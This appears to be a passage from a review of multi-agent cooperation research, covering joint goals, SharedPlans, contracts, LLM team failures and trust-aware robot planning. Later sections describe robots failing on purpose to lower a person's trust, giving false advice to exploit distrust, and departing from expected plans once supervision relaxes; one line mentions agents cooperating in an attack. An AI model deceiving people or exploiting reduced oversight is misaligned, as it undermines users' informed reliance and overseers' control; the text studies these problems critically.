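Other recent work also rewards agents for another's success, but without the elaborate planning. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), each agent sees the others' actions during training but not their rewards. It learns a model of its own reward and uses this to estimate theirs, a simple kind of empathy. This works best where the same events, such as eating an apple or reaching an open door, reward everyone in the same way. An agent that judged Ana's interests by its own would miss those it doesn't share, such as her need to pay rent.

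*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes AI agents trained in teams on a collective reward, in which teammates' progress counts as much as an agent's own. Early in training, a specialist agent's reasoning included a plan or offer to help a teammate in 10% of team runs, and this share rose towards 60% near the end. The measure counts plans and offers, so it doesn't show how much help teammates received or whether it was useful, and the paper doesn't claim that the pattern is general. Still, the agents learned to think about helping without anyone defining help for them, much as the robots in the grid worked out exchange.

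### Relationships as costs

All these rewards locate a relationship in how much each agent values what happens to the other. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, point out that this can't capture everything. Co-workers may care a lot about each other's success and still be on formal terms. Chen and colleagues treat a relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall, that makes some actions more costly:

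cost = effort + risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

The second part is the discomfort of an action that makes people vulnerable to each other, such as eating from the same dish. Intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows.

Suppose that γ is 1 and that biting into the same burrito has a risk of 4 and takes no effort. Fetching a knife removes the risk but takes an effort of 1. Close friends with an intimacy of 0.9 have a discomfort of 0.4, so they share the burrito without a knife. Colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2 have a discomfort of 3.2, so they fetch the knife. Someone who sees two people biting into the same burrito can infer that they are close. If the nearest knife is so far away that fetching it takes an effort of 5, both pairs share without one, and the observer learns little about how close they are.

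A language model lists what else the two people could have done and scores each option for risk, effort and how well it satisfies their wishes. This lets the method work on written stories about everyday life, which a grid world could not represent. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured what people inferred about the characters' desires, surroundings and relationships.

Chen and colleagues studied how observers interpret behaviour and didn't build an agent that acts on the formula. A builder could add the discomfort term to a robot's objective as a penalty, which would supply one of the conventions that the Social MDP lacks. The penalty would complement a weight on the other agent's payoff, since a robot that keeps a polite distance may still have an objective that ignores what happens to others. The formula treats the two people as a single actor with a shared goal,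 and doesn't explain how two separate agents come to share one.

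## Joint goals, commitments and shared plans

Ana and her household robot both want the kitchen table in the garden, and each knows that the other wants it. They pick it up, one at each end. Halfway across the kitchen, the robot works out that the table is too wide to fit through any door or window in the house. A sensible agent gives up a goal it believes is impossible, so the robot puts down its end and goes to vacuum the hall, while Ana is still holding the other end and doesn't know why the robot stopped.

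Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, make the same point with two drivers. A is to lead B towards B's home until B recognises the road. Both intend this, and they mutually believe that they do, meaning that each believes it, each believes that the other believes it, and so on. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, these intentions and beliefs don't stop him from speeding away.

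The arrangement can also fail when neither driver has discovered anything. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over. Such misunderstandings can happen even when both drivers openly want the same result.

### The joint persistent goal

In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue that agents who act together share certain mental states, which adds overhead but lets their arrangement survive some failures and misunderstandings. They start with a single agent's commitment. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if it believes that *p* is not yet true, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that its reason *q* for wanting *p* has gone. For Ana, *p* is that the table is in the garden, and *q* might be that she is giving a dinner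 there tonight.

Treating the two agents as one and replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout does not give a workable definition of a joint goal. The robot may be the only one who knows that the table is too wide, and it then has to drop the goal. But under this definition, both must keep the goal until they mutually believe that it is impossible, so they never had a joint goal in the first place. Letting each agent quit as soon as mutual belief lapses is no better, because any doubt about the partner would then dissolve the agreement.

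Cohen and Levesque's solution is a weaker kind of goal, which an agent can still hold after learning that the original one is finished. In the version that Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, take from the 1991 paper, agents *x* and *y* have a joint persistent goal to achieve *p*, relative to *q*, when three conditions hold:

1. They mutually believe that *p* is not true now.
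2. They mutually believe that both of them want *p* to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* is false, they mutually believe that each holds *p* as a weak goal.

An agent holds *p* as a weak goal if it is in one of four situations:

- It believes that *p* is not yet true and wants it to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true and wants both agents to mutually believe this.
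- It believes that *p* will never be true and wants both to mutually believe this.
- It believes that *q* is false and wants both to mutually believe this.

The 1990 paper's definition of a weak goal left out the last situation, so it didn't cover an agent that privately learns the dinner has been cancelled.

When the robot finds that the table is too wide, the joint goal ends, since one partner no longer wants *p*. But the third condition still binds the robot. Levesque and colleagues prove that it now has a persistent goal of making its discovery mutually believed, so in practice it has to tell Ana. It also has to tell her if it alone notices that they have succeeded. Levesque and colleagues think this duty explains why contracts usually name concrete deliverables.

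The definition also requires Ana to keep lifting even if she suspects that the robot has given up, because a suspicion about the partner is not one of the conditions that end the goal. Levesque and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that she can count on the robot to tell her if she is wasting her effort, and that if everyone quit at the first doubt, joint projects would collapse much as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

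All this assumes that the agents can always reach mutual belief, which they can't if messages can get lost. When the robot reports that the table won't fit and Ana answers "OK", she can't be sure that her answer arrived. If the robot confirms it, the robot can't be sure that its confirmation arrived either. Taken literally, the definition would require them to keep confirming forever. Levesque and colleagues point out that *q* can contain an expiry date. If Ana and the robot agree that the plan lapses at six o'clock and both have reliable clocks, neither has to send a message when it does.

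### From definition to working teams

For Smith and Cohen, a joint goal starts with a request and a confirmation. By asking the robot to help, Ana already takes on the duties of a team member, such as telling it if she changes her mind. If the robot confirms, they have a joint persistent goal, and if it refuses, she is free of those duties. Smith and Cohen assume that agents are sincere and never want each other to believe something false. Without that assumption, Ana would also have to estimate how much to trust the robot's promise.

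Guy Hoffman complained in a reading note on *Teamwork* that its definitions were too far from any implementation and added little to what people already think joint activity is. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* gives some reason to disagree. Tambe built simulated helicopter pilots for military training, at first with hand-written coordination rules for each situation. During demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, the teams failed in ways nobody had planned for. One commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving his company at the battle position. Another pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling anyone, so the company planned a long detour to avoid it.

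Both pilots broke the duty to report that a joint goal was over. A programmer could fix each failure with another special rule, but new failures kept appearing as the missions grew. Tambe instead gave the agents a general model of teamwork, called STEAM, with about 300 rules that don't refer to helicopters. He used it for three teams, one of which played simulated football.

Following the definition isn't enough to handle some failures. In one exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and couldn't tell the rest of the company, which waited indefinitely for its report. STEAM therefore has team members watch whether their partners can still do their parts and reassign the work if they can't. It also weighs the resources and risk involved in sending a message against the harm of leaving teammates uninformed, whereas the definition requires the message regardless.

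### Commitment and obligation

Cohen and Levesque's "duty" to inform the partner is a goal the agent has. If the robot lost that goal, it would no longer satisfy the definition, but the definition would not give Ana a right to complain. Philosophers such as Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela, whose accounts *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative* summarises, hold that agreements bind people together because they create obligations. This is closer to what people mean by a commitment. A logical theory of friendship also builds on commitment.

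Cristiano Castelfranchi proposed a notion of social commitment from one agent to another, and argued that it doesn't reduce to what either privately intends. Panzarasa, Jennings and Norman (2001), in *Social Mental Shaping*, think this notion still misses a lot of social influence. A secretary may take on the goal of helping the boss while the boss's post is vacant, when there is nobody yet to be committed to. Similarly, if the maker of Ana's robot trained it to help whoever owns it, the robot would have the goal of helping her before she asked for anything, but would owe her nothing until it agreed to a particular job.

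Mutual belief may also be unnecessary for joint action. Suppose Ana agreed to carry the table only because she thought the robot would keep going if it rained, when in fact it would have dropped its end. It doesn't rain, and the table reaches the garden. Most people would say they carried it together, although Ana was wrong about how committed the robot was. This objection matters less to an engineer, because the definition is meant to keep a team working together when problems such as rain do arise.

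### SharedPlans

A joint persistent goal doesn't determine who does what. Grosz and Kraus (1996) made this division of work the centre of their theory in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*. In their main example, Kate and Dan are making dinner. Kate will make the appetiser, Dan will make lasagne, and they will make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she does need to know whether they both want the same pan. They both need to know all the steps for the dessert.

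Grosz and Kraus call such an arrangement a SharedPlan. To have one, the members of a group need:

- mutual belief in a recipe, which is a set of smaller actions that together amount to the whole;
- an intention, held by each member, that the group do the whole action;
- an intention, held by each member, that the others succeed in their parts;
- a plan for each part, which belongs to one member or is a smaller SharedPlan.

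The second and third items rely on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something happen. Dan intends to make the lasagne. He can't intend to make Kate's appetiser, since that is her job, but he can intend that she succeed. That intention gives him a reason to leave her the pan she needs or tell her that the mushrooms have gone off. Grosz and Kraus wanted to avoid relying on a group mind or irreducible "we-intention". One practical reason is that a group mental state seems to require designing all possible teammates together.

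In a full SharedPlan, every part has a recipe and somebody to carry it out, down to actions an agent can perform directly. People rarely start with a full plan and may never have one, so much of Grosz and Kraus's theory is about partial plans. Kate may have settled on mushroom puffs without knowing how to make them, or the two cooks may not have decided who washes up. They may also decide to buy the dessert from someone else. A plan can become less complete when a step fails.

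An agent with no recipe still has a partial plan, but only if it intends to find a recipe and has a full plan for finding one. For example, Kate has a plan to assemble a bicycle from a kit if she knows that the instructions are in the box and intends to read them. Without this condition, merely wanting an assembled bicycle could count as having a plan.

### The garden table in both theories

Now suppose Ana and the robot have agreed to take the table through the back door, but it only fits through the front. The two theories require different things of them as the evening goes on.

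| What happens | Joint persistent goal | SharedPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has decided who takes the heavy end | No guidance | Both intend that somebody take it, so one of them volunteers or asks |
| The robot finds that the back door is too narrow | The table can still reach the garden, so the robot has no duty to speak | The recipe has failed, so they need to agree on another |
| Ana struggles on the steps | The robot still wants the table outside, so doing its own part is not enough | The robot also intends that Ana succeed in her part, so it slows down or takes more of the weight |
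| The guests cancel, and only Ana knows | Ana must tell the robot | Ana has to work out that the robot needs to know, for instance because they must put the table back |

The narrow door example shows a gap in the joint persistent goal. The robot knows something that Ana badly needs to know, but the definition doesn't require it to tell her because the goal is still achievable. The joint persistent goal handles the cancelled dinner better than a SharedPlan does, because it includes a duty to report. Tambe points out that under a SharedPlan, an agent would send the same message only after further reasoning about what each partner needs for the next step.

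Tambe's agents combine the two. They form a joint commitment to the whole mission and a separate one to each step they take together. If "carry it through the back door" is a joint goal of its own, the robot has to report as soon as that step becomes impossible. Designers can also mark which facts a later step depends on, so that a scout reports both that it has finished and where the enemy is.

### Inferring cooperation and planning as one

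Neither theory gives an agent a way to tell whether someone who has made no promise is cooperating. *Coordinate to Cooperate or Compete* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2016) proposes a probabilistic method. In its model, a cooperating agent imagines a single planner controlling both agents, finds the pair of actions that is best for the group, and carries out its own action from that pair, while a competing agent predicts the other's moves and responds in its own interest. Each mode makes some moves more likely than others, so an observer can use inverse planning to infer from an agent's moves whether it is cooperating or competing. The researchers compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of people playing each other in simple video games.

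A small example shows how the inference could guide the robot. It is waiting at the left end of the table, and Ana is crossing the kitchen. If she is planning jointly with the robot, she should head for the right end, and the robot expects each of her steps to go that way with a probability of 0.9. If she is doing something else, the probability is 0.5. The robot starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely. After one step to the right, the probability that she is cooperating is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 0.64. It rises to 0.76 after the second step and 0.85 after the third. If lifting together is worth 4 and lifting alone cracks the table, for a loss of 16, the robot should lift only when the probability is above 0.8, so it should wait for the third step.

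Agents that plan as one may still choose different plans when two are equally good. If the front and side doors are both wide enough, Ana's imagined planner may choose the front while the robot's chooses the side. *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation* (Ning Tang and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem with a model in which each agent imagines a "we" that has one goal and directs everyone. No agent knows this goal, so each infers it from every agent's actions, including its own.

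Suppose Ana and the robot each think the two doors are equally likely to be the one "we" want, guess one, and pull a little towards it. If they pull the same way, both take this as evidence about what "we" want, which makes them more likely to pull that way next time. Otherwise, they learn nothing and try again. The chance that they pull in different directions on all of the first three tries is one in eight. Tang and colleagues tested the model with simulated hunters who had to chase one of several equally good targets together. These hunters settled on a target and did better than hunters trained to maximise a shared reward.

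Such agents can start cooperating without exchanging messages, which Smith and Cohen's team members can't. But they also have no duty to report, so if the robot discovers that the table won't fit and lets go, Ana has to infer what happened from its behaviour, just as she did at the start.

### When a joint goal is worth forming

Most research on teamwork assumes that cooperating is the right thing to do. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* drops this assumption. For an agent, the goals worth pursuing are those that reward it and that are either achievable alone or shared by a teammate:

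worthwhile goals = own goals ∩ (teammates' goals ∪ solo goals)

In one of the two test games, a pair of agents moves around a grid. Each corner gives an agent a reward of 1 or 0, depending on its goals, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives 0.2 to an agent that arrives alone. An agent can't move again once it has reached any of these tiles. If *p* is the probability that the teammate will come to the same corner, the expected reward from a corner that gives 1 is *p*, so the agent should try to cooperate whenever *p* is above 0.2. In the other game, agents collect apples, oranges and plums, some of which are too heavy for one agent.

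The paper's method, GRILL, first learns how to pursue goals and then which goal to choose. Every agent can walk up to an apple and pick it in the same way, but whether to go for the apple depends on who else is there. The first stage uses a record of other agents' behaviour, divided into segments in which an agent pursued one goal. A neural network labels each segment without being given the true goal, and learns which actions go with each label. In the second stage, the agent learns by trial and error which label to choose in each situation. A variant called GRILL-M also learns to predict the teammate's actions.

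The researchers compared GRILL with three other learning methods, training each 20 times per game. GRILL earned more on average in both games, but the gap was small in the corner game when the agents had at least one goal in common. When they had no goals in common, all the methods did badly in that game because the agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. The simplest method went to the centre less than 30% of the time. Noise in the signals about the teammate's goals can't explain much of this, because an agent that took a signal at face value would get a single goal wrong only about 1% of the time.

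GRILL did much better in the fruit game, where it went for worthwhile fruit over 90% of the time whether or not the goals overlapped. The other methods often tried to pick fruit that would have earned them nothing. But GRILL passed up chances to cooperate on heavy fruit slightly more often than the other methods did, which suggests that an agent can avoid pointless joint projects and may still miss useful ones.

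Predicting the teammate's actions helped most when the agent knew little about the teammate's goals. In the fruit game, GRILL-M earned 5.5% more than GRILL with the usual clear signal of those goals, 95% more with a very noisy signal, and 143% more with no signal. So an agent that can ask what its partner wants may gain little from modelling that partner.

The experiments had only two agents, and both could see everything. The agent also learned when a teammate was useful but made no commitment to that teammate, so it could abandon a heavy plum as soon as something better turned up. That may be fine for picking fruit, but Ana would object if the robot did the same with the table.

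### Binding contracts

An agent that might back out can make its promise credible by agreeing to a penalty for breaking it. Suppose Ana's and Ben's agents, in their prisoner's dilemma, sign a contract that requires anyone who exaggerates to transfer *t* points to the other side. Against an honest partner, exaggerating now yields 5 − *t* and honesty still yields 3, so honesty is better if *t* is above 2. Against an exaggerator, honesty now yields *t* and exaggerating still yields 1, since the two transfers cancel out. With *t* = 3, even purely selfish agents should be honest.

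Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell built contracts of this kind into reinforcement learning in *Get It in Writing* (2023). Agents can propose binding transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game, and the others can accept or refuse. The paper proves that if all agents can see everything in the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, rational play leads to the best total outcome for the group.

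Visibility is the difficult condition. If recruiters catch only one exaggeration in ten, the payment has to be above 20 to have the same effect, and Ana may not be able to afford that. Similarly, Levesque and colleagues observe that international treaties usually depend on verification, because any suspicion between the parties destroys the mutual belief that a joint commitment needs. Contracts can work between parties that distrust each other, but only for conduct that somebody can check and that somebody thought to write down. For example, an agent contracted to carry the table through the back door might not mention the front one.

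### Commitments between language models

Language models can make promises in plain words, so they can easily produce Smith and Cohen's request and confirmation, but keeping the promises is harder. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, sorts the failures of language-model teams into 14 kinds. Several resemble the failures of Tambe's helicopters. Agents withhold information a teammate needs, ignore what teammates tell them, stop before the task is finished, or carry on because they don't recognise that it is over.

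*CooperBench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests commitments more directly. Two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program, and the features can clash unless the agents coordinate. Pairs succeeded less often than a single agent that added both features. Many of their messages were vague, badly timed or wrong. Agents also departed from what they had agreed, even when they had communicated well, and often misjudged what their partner would do.

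These results suggest that more conversation alone won't fix such teams. An agent can write "I'll leave the login function alone" and then edit it an hour later, because the promise is one sentence in a long text and nothing forces the agent to consult it. Tambe's agents kept their joint goals in an explicit record that determined what they did next. Designers could similarly store each promise a language model makes separately and check every edit against it. This would work well for promises about files and functions, but less well for a promise to tell a partner anything important, because a program or model would first have to judge what was important.

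Weak teamwork on coding tasks also doesn't imply weak teamwork on other tasks. Agents can cooperate well with each other against outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

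## Trust as a quantity to estimate and influence

Smith and Cohen assume that team members are sincere, so a partner can rely on any promise. Ana can't assume this about her household robot, and even a sincere robot may drop her glasses. How much she lets it do alone depends on her trust, which is her readiness to rely on it when it could fail or harm her. The robot can't observe her trust, but it can estimate it from her behaviour, and anything the robot does in front of her may change that trust.

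### Three definitions

Castelfranchi, who proposed the notion of social commitment, also developed a theory of trust with Rino Falcone. In their theory, trust is relative to a goal, so Ana could trust a robot with the plates but still wash the glasses herself. She trusts it to wash the glasses if she believes it is able (competence) and willing (disposition) to do so. To rely on it, she must also believe that she needs its help, or is at least better off with it.

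This definition makes it possible to measure competence and willingness separately for each task, as probabilities. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) develops a formal logic for such beliefs. In one example, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If she gives him her money, he can turn their combined 15 dollars into 40, then either split it evenly or keep it all. Nobody doubts Bob's competence, so Alice's trust depends only on the probability *q* that he will share. If she cares only about her own money, she should give it to him when 20*q* is above 10, that is, when she thinks he is more likely to share than not.

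People can also be wrong about whether they need help. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes real dependence from believed dependence, because someone may rely on an agent for a job that the agent can't do and that they could have done themselves.

Castelfranchi and Falcone built on earlier research about organisations by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. This willingness depends on how one perceives the other party's ability, benevolence (meaning well) and integrity (keeping to principles one accepts). A researcher can therefore ask Ana to rate the robot on each quality, and separately observe what risks she takes, such as leaving the room while it handles the glasses. If the robot was skilful and kind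 to her but lied to her guests, it would score well on ability and benevolence but badly on integrity.

Lee and See (2004), writing about automation, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in an uncertain situation that leaves them vulnerable. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, adopt this definition and stress that an attitude differs from the behaviour it influences. A questionnaire measures Ana's attitude, while a record of how often she takes over from the robot measures her behaviour. The two can differ, since she may distrust the robot but let it carry on because her hands are full. The definition also implies that letting a robot pick up a plastic bottle is hardly a sign of trust, because a dropped bottle does no harm.

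Most research on robots measures only perceived competence, because researchers assume that people don't suspect a machine of bad intentions. Kuipers compares trusting an AI system's decisions today to trusting a climbing rope, which either holds or doesn't. Treating trust this way works for a robot arm, but less well for an agent that can choose what to tell its user.

### Planning around a person's trust

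Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a POMDP in which the latent variable is a person's trust. A robot arm and a person clear a table that holds three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either takes it first or lets the robot try. The reward to the team depends on what happens:

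| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over | Robot should try if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

The last column is calculated from the others. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, letting it try the glass is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 9 on average. Taking over is worth 0, so the person should let it try only when *p* is above 0.75.

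The model treats trust as a single number θ between 1 and 7. It includes a rule for how θ affects the person's choices and another for how the outcome changes θ.

When the robot reaches for an object, the person forms a belief *b* about how likely it is to succeed. This belief depends on θ and on the object. She then compares the expected reward of letting it try with the 0 she gets for taking over:

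*P*(she lets it try) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*E*)), where *E* = *b* × (reward for success) + (1 − *b*) × (reward for failure)

For the glass, *E* is 12*b* − 9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding lets it try about 5% of the time. At 75% she lets it try half the time, and at 90% about 86% of the time. Oddly, because the formula depends on the absolute size of the rewards, someone who is certain that the robot will succeed still takes over on 27% of the bottles, but only 5% of the glasses.

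After each object, trust takes a new value with a mean of αθ + β and some random variation. The values of α and β depend on the object and the outcome, so dropping a can may affect trust differently from lifting a bottle.

The robot can't observe θ, so it infers θ from the person's choices, as in inverse planning. Suppose Ana takes the can herself 20% of the time when her trust is high and 70% of the time when it is low, and the robot initially considers both equally likely. If she lets the robot try, the probability that her trust is high rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If she takes the can, it falls to about 22%.

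Because the planner looks ahead, it values an action both for its immediate reward and for what it reveals about trust or how it changes trust. Suppose the robot can lift the glass reliably, but Ana doesn't know this and would take the glass 60% of the time if the robot started with it. The expected reward from the glass is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If watching the robot handle three bottles first lowers that 60% to 20%, the expected reward rises to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. The bottles have to be cleared anyway, so starting with them has almost no downside.

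### What happened with real people

Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people recruited online. Participants, who knew the rewards, watched videos of the robot reaching for each object, chose whether to take over, saw the result and then rated their trust. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. Participants rated how predictable and dependable the robot was, how well it would cope with similar situations and how much they trusted it overall, but not whether it meant well.

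Trust rose when the robot succeeded and fell when it failed, and it fell further if it had been high. When people took over, their trust stayed level or fell slightly, probably because they never saw what the robot would have done. If the robot reaches for the glass too early, people may therefore take over before it can gain their trust by succeeding.

The evidence that trust explains people's choices is weaker. The trust model fitted the choices only slightly better than a model in which people's confidence in the robot never changes (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4, where higher is better), even though the trust model had two coefficients per object instead of one.

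The researchers then tested the planner on 201 new people online and 20 people in a laboratory with a real robot. Half of each group worked with a robot that used the trust planner, which estimated trust without seeing the questionnaires. This robot took the bottles first and the glass last. The other half worked with a robot that ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. Both robots always succeeded.

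Teams with the trust planner earned significantly more in both tests. Online, people on these teams intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than people working with the other robot. In the laboratory, nobody working with the trust planner intervened for the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Early successes raised trust more than later ones, so people who let the comparison robot lift the glass at the start quickly came to trust it. The trust planner's advantage was that people's trust had already grown by the time it reached for the glass. However, the tests don't show that a robot needs a POMDP to build trust first. The comparison robot started with the glass, the object people were most afraid to let it touch, and a simple rule of starting with the safest object might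 have done as well as the planner.

### When more trust makes things worse

If the robot instead drops the glass nine times out of ten, letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average. If Ana's trust then grows and she takes the glass only 20% of the time instead of 60%, the expected result falls from −3.1 to −6.2. With a reliable robot, the same rise in trust increased the expected result by 1.2.

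The team needs calibrated trust, which matches the agent's trustworthiness in the task at hand. People may underuse a good robot if they trust it too little, or leave a bad one unsupervised if they trust it too much. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models a human supervisor who, as she trusts a robot more, becomes less likely to watch it and slower to stop it when she does watch. At low trust, the robot can follow the plan she expects or explain itself, both of which may take more effort. Once it has earned her trust, it can save effort by switching to plans that would have surprised her, provided its model of the task is correct, as the paper assumes. If the model is wrong, the supervisor is least likely to notice when the robot has the most freedom to depart from the plan she expects.

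Chen and colleagues calculated how their robot would act if its planner included a high chance of dropping the glass. The robot started with the glass, because people are most likely to take over before they have seen it succeed. The researchers then added the option of failing on purpose and cut the reward for each bottle from 1 to 0.3. Now the robot reached for the can first, to test how much the person trusted it. If she took the can, her trust was already low and the robot didn't need to lower it. If she let the robot take the can, it deliberately failed with the bottles before reaching for the glass, so that she would step in.

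The change in the bottles' reward is important. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 of reward, and each percentage point it adds to the chance that she takes the glass saves 0.078. The trick is therefore worthwhile if it raises that chance by about 12 points. With the original reward of 1 per bottle, it would have to raise the chance by 38 points.

In 10,000 simulated runs, this planner averaged −1.36, while a robot that tried to maximise trust averaged −1.65. The difference is small, but it supports the claim that maximising trust can hurt the team. Chen and colleagues did not test deliberate failure on people, and they gave the robot no way to speak or to leave the glass alone. A robot that could say "please take the glass" might score up to 2.9 (2 for the can and 0.3 for each bottle) if the person let it handle everything else.

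### Reverse psychology

Guo, Shi and Yang found a stranger way for a planner to exploit distrust. In their simulation, a robot and a person search 15 buildings for threats. The robot scans each building and advises the person whether to put on protective gear, which takes time but prevents injury. The person's probability of following the advice equals their trust in the robot, which rises when the advice is right and falls twice as fast when it is wrong.

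The robot's best advice depends on what she does when she doesn't follow it. She might use her own judgement, or she might do the opposite of what the robot recommends, which is the reverse psychology model. Suppose the second model holds, her trust is 0.2, and there is a threat. She will wear the gear 20% of the time if the robot honestly advises her to, and 80% of the time if it tells her not to bother, so the robot does better by lying. When she discovers the threat, her trust falls further, which makes her more likely to do the opposite at the next building. Very low trust is then almost as useful to the robot as very high trust, and if her trust is near the midpoint, the robot may lower it on purpose.

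If she uses her own judgement instead, false advice can only mislead her, and the planner stays honest. The table shows the average mission score when trust starts at a third and the robot's scanner is accurate. Scores closer to zero are better.

| | She does the opposite | She uses her own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects the opposite | −768 | −809 |
| Robot expects her own judgement | −878 | −711 |

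Manipulation gains 110 points if the robot is right about her and loses 98 if it is wrong. By score alone, it is worthwhile only if the robot thinks she is more than about 47% likely to do the opposite. That would be a bold assumption. Guo and colleagues cite research showing that people sometimes behave this way towards each other, but they did not test any people themselves. Final trust was also much lower with the manipulative robot (0.22 compared with 0.48), which would matter for any later mission.

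### Is this manipulation?

One argument for the robot failing on purpose is that the person trusted it too much with the glass, and the failure brings her trust closer to how reliable the robot actually is. It may also have saved her from broken glass.

But she now also wrongly believes that the robot can't pick up a bottle. Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition exposes this problem because it includes a separate belief for each task. The robot's deliberate failure corrects her trust in it with glasses by making her trust it too little with bottles, and tomorrow she may carry all the bottles herself. The model leaves out this loss because it represents trust as a single number and ends when the table is clear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that modeling trust with several dimensions might be more accurate. The robot also hides that it is failing on purpose, and she would probably object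 if she found out.

Building trust with easy tasks can also mislead people, because lifting bottles is weak evidence that a robot can lift a wine glass. The strategy did no harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments because the robot was reliable and had the same reward as the person. But an agent that earns subscription income whenever Ana relies on it would have a reason to build her trust this way even if it were bad at the harder tasks.

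For the search mission, Guo and colleagues propose rewarding the robot for gaining trust. In their 2021 simulation, the robot got a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right. The bonus started at about 30 points and shrank almost to nothing by the last building. This stopped most of the manipulation, but only partly solved the problem when trust started low. Even with the bonus, a robot that expected reverse psychology ended with a trust of 0.35, well below the 0.48 of the robot that expected people to use their own judgement.

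Nobody knew how large such a bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, address this with reward shaping, which means adding an extra reward to steer what an agent learns or plans. They choose a function Φ that gives a value to each state of trust, and pay the robot for changes in it:

bonus = γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

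γ is the discount factor. If γ is 1, the bonuses along the way cancel, and the total is Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. The robot can't earn extra reward by lowering trust and then winning it back. It will also never give up more task reward than it gains in the final value of Φ.

Suppose Φ is 10 times the person's trust. A manipulative plan earns 50 and ends with a trust of 0.2, while an honest plan earns 46 and ends with 0.7. Leaving out the starting value of Φ, which is the same for both, the bonus adds 2 to the manipulative plan and 7 to the honest one. The totals are 52 and 53, so the robot is honest and the team loses 4. If the honest plan had earned only 44, the totals would be 52 and 51, and the robot would manipulate the person. The bonuses differ by 5, so the robot will accept a team loss of at most 5 to be honest. In the simulation, raising the permitted loss made the robot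 honest in more situations, but not in all of them, even at the highest setting.

A more serious problem with applying this to real people is that they can trust an agent for reasons other than its accuracy. In these simulations, trust rises only when the robot gives correct advice, so rewarding trust also rewards accuracy. But Ana might also trust an agent because it flatters her, and a bonus for her trust would then reward flattery. A bonus for higher trust is also wrong for the robot that drops glasses. Guo and colleagues sketch a version that rewards moving trust towards a chosen level, which could be low, but they didn't test it.

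### Rewarding trustworthy conduct directly

Kuipers would reward the agent for acting in a trustworthy way, whatever the other party believes. This avoids rewarding flattery. He rejects the usual hope that repeated dealings will make selfish agents trustworthy, because that result is fragile and depends on implausible assumptions about how much agents can remember and infer. He proposes a bonus for cooperating and a penalty for defecting instead, but admits that whether they work depends on their size.

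In the dilemma between Ana's and Ben's agents, an agent does better by cooperating with a cooperator only if the bonus and penalty add up to more than 2. Against a defector, cooperating gives up only 1 point, so a sum above 1 is enough. If the sum is 1.5, the agent exploits partners who deserve its trust and cooperates with those who don't, just as an agent with a social preference weight of 1/2 does. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the sum must exceed 20. A fixed reward for trustworthiness is therefore too small when the stakes are high, which is when people most need the agent to be trustworthy.

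The same holds for a penalty on deliberate failure. Suppose failing with the three bottles makes Ana 40 percentage points more likely to take the glass. Failing then saves 3.1 and gives up at most 0.9, so a penalty of 0.75 for each deliberate failure is just enough to prevent it. If a broken glass lost the team 90 instead of 9, the penalty would have to be more than 10.

A rule that removes deliberate failure from the robot's options works regardless of the stakes, and it has little downside here. Without that option, Chen and colleagues' planner started with the glass. It still chose the order of objects for its effect on the person, but any drop she saw was an accident. Such rules are harder to write for an agent that talks, because it can mislead people in far more ways than a robot arm can.

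### Relying on language agents

People can usually see whether a robot arm has succeeded, but Ana often can't tell whether a language agent's letter to an employer is good, so she judges it partly by how it sounds. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a language agent can sound confident, warm and empathetic regardless of its competence. They argue that designers should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Warmth may also make people attached to a system, which is different from trusting it with a task.

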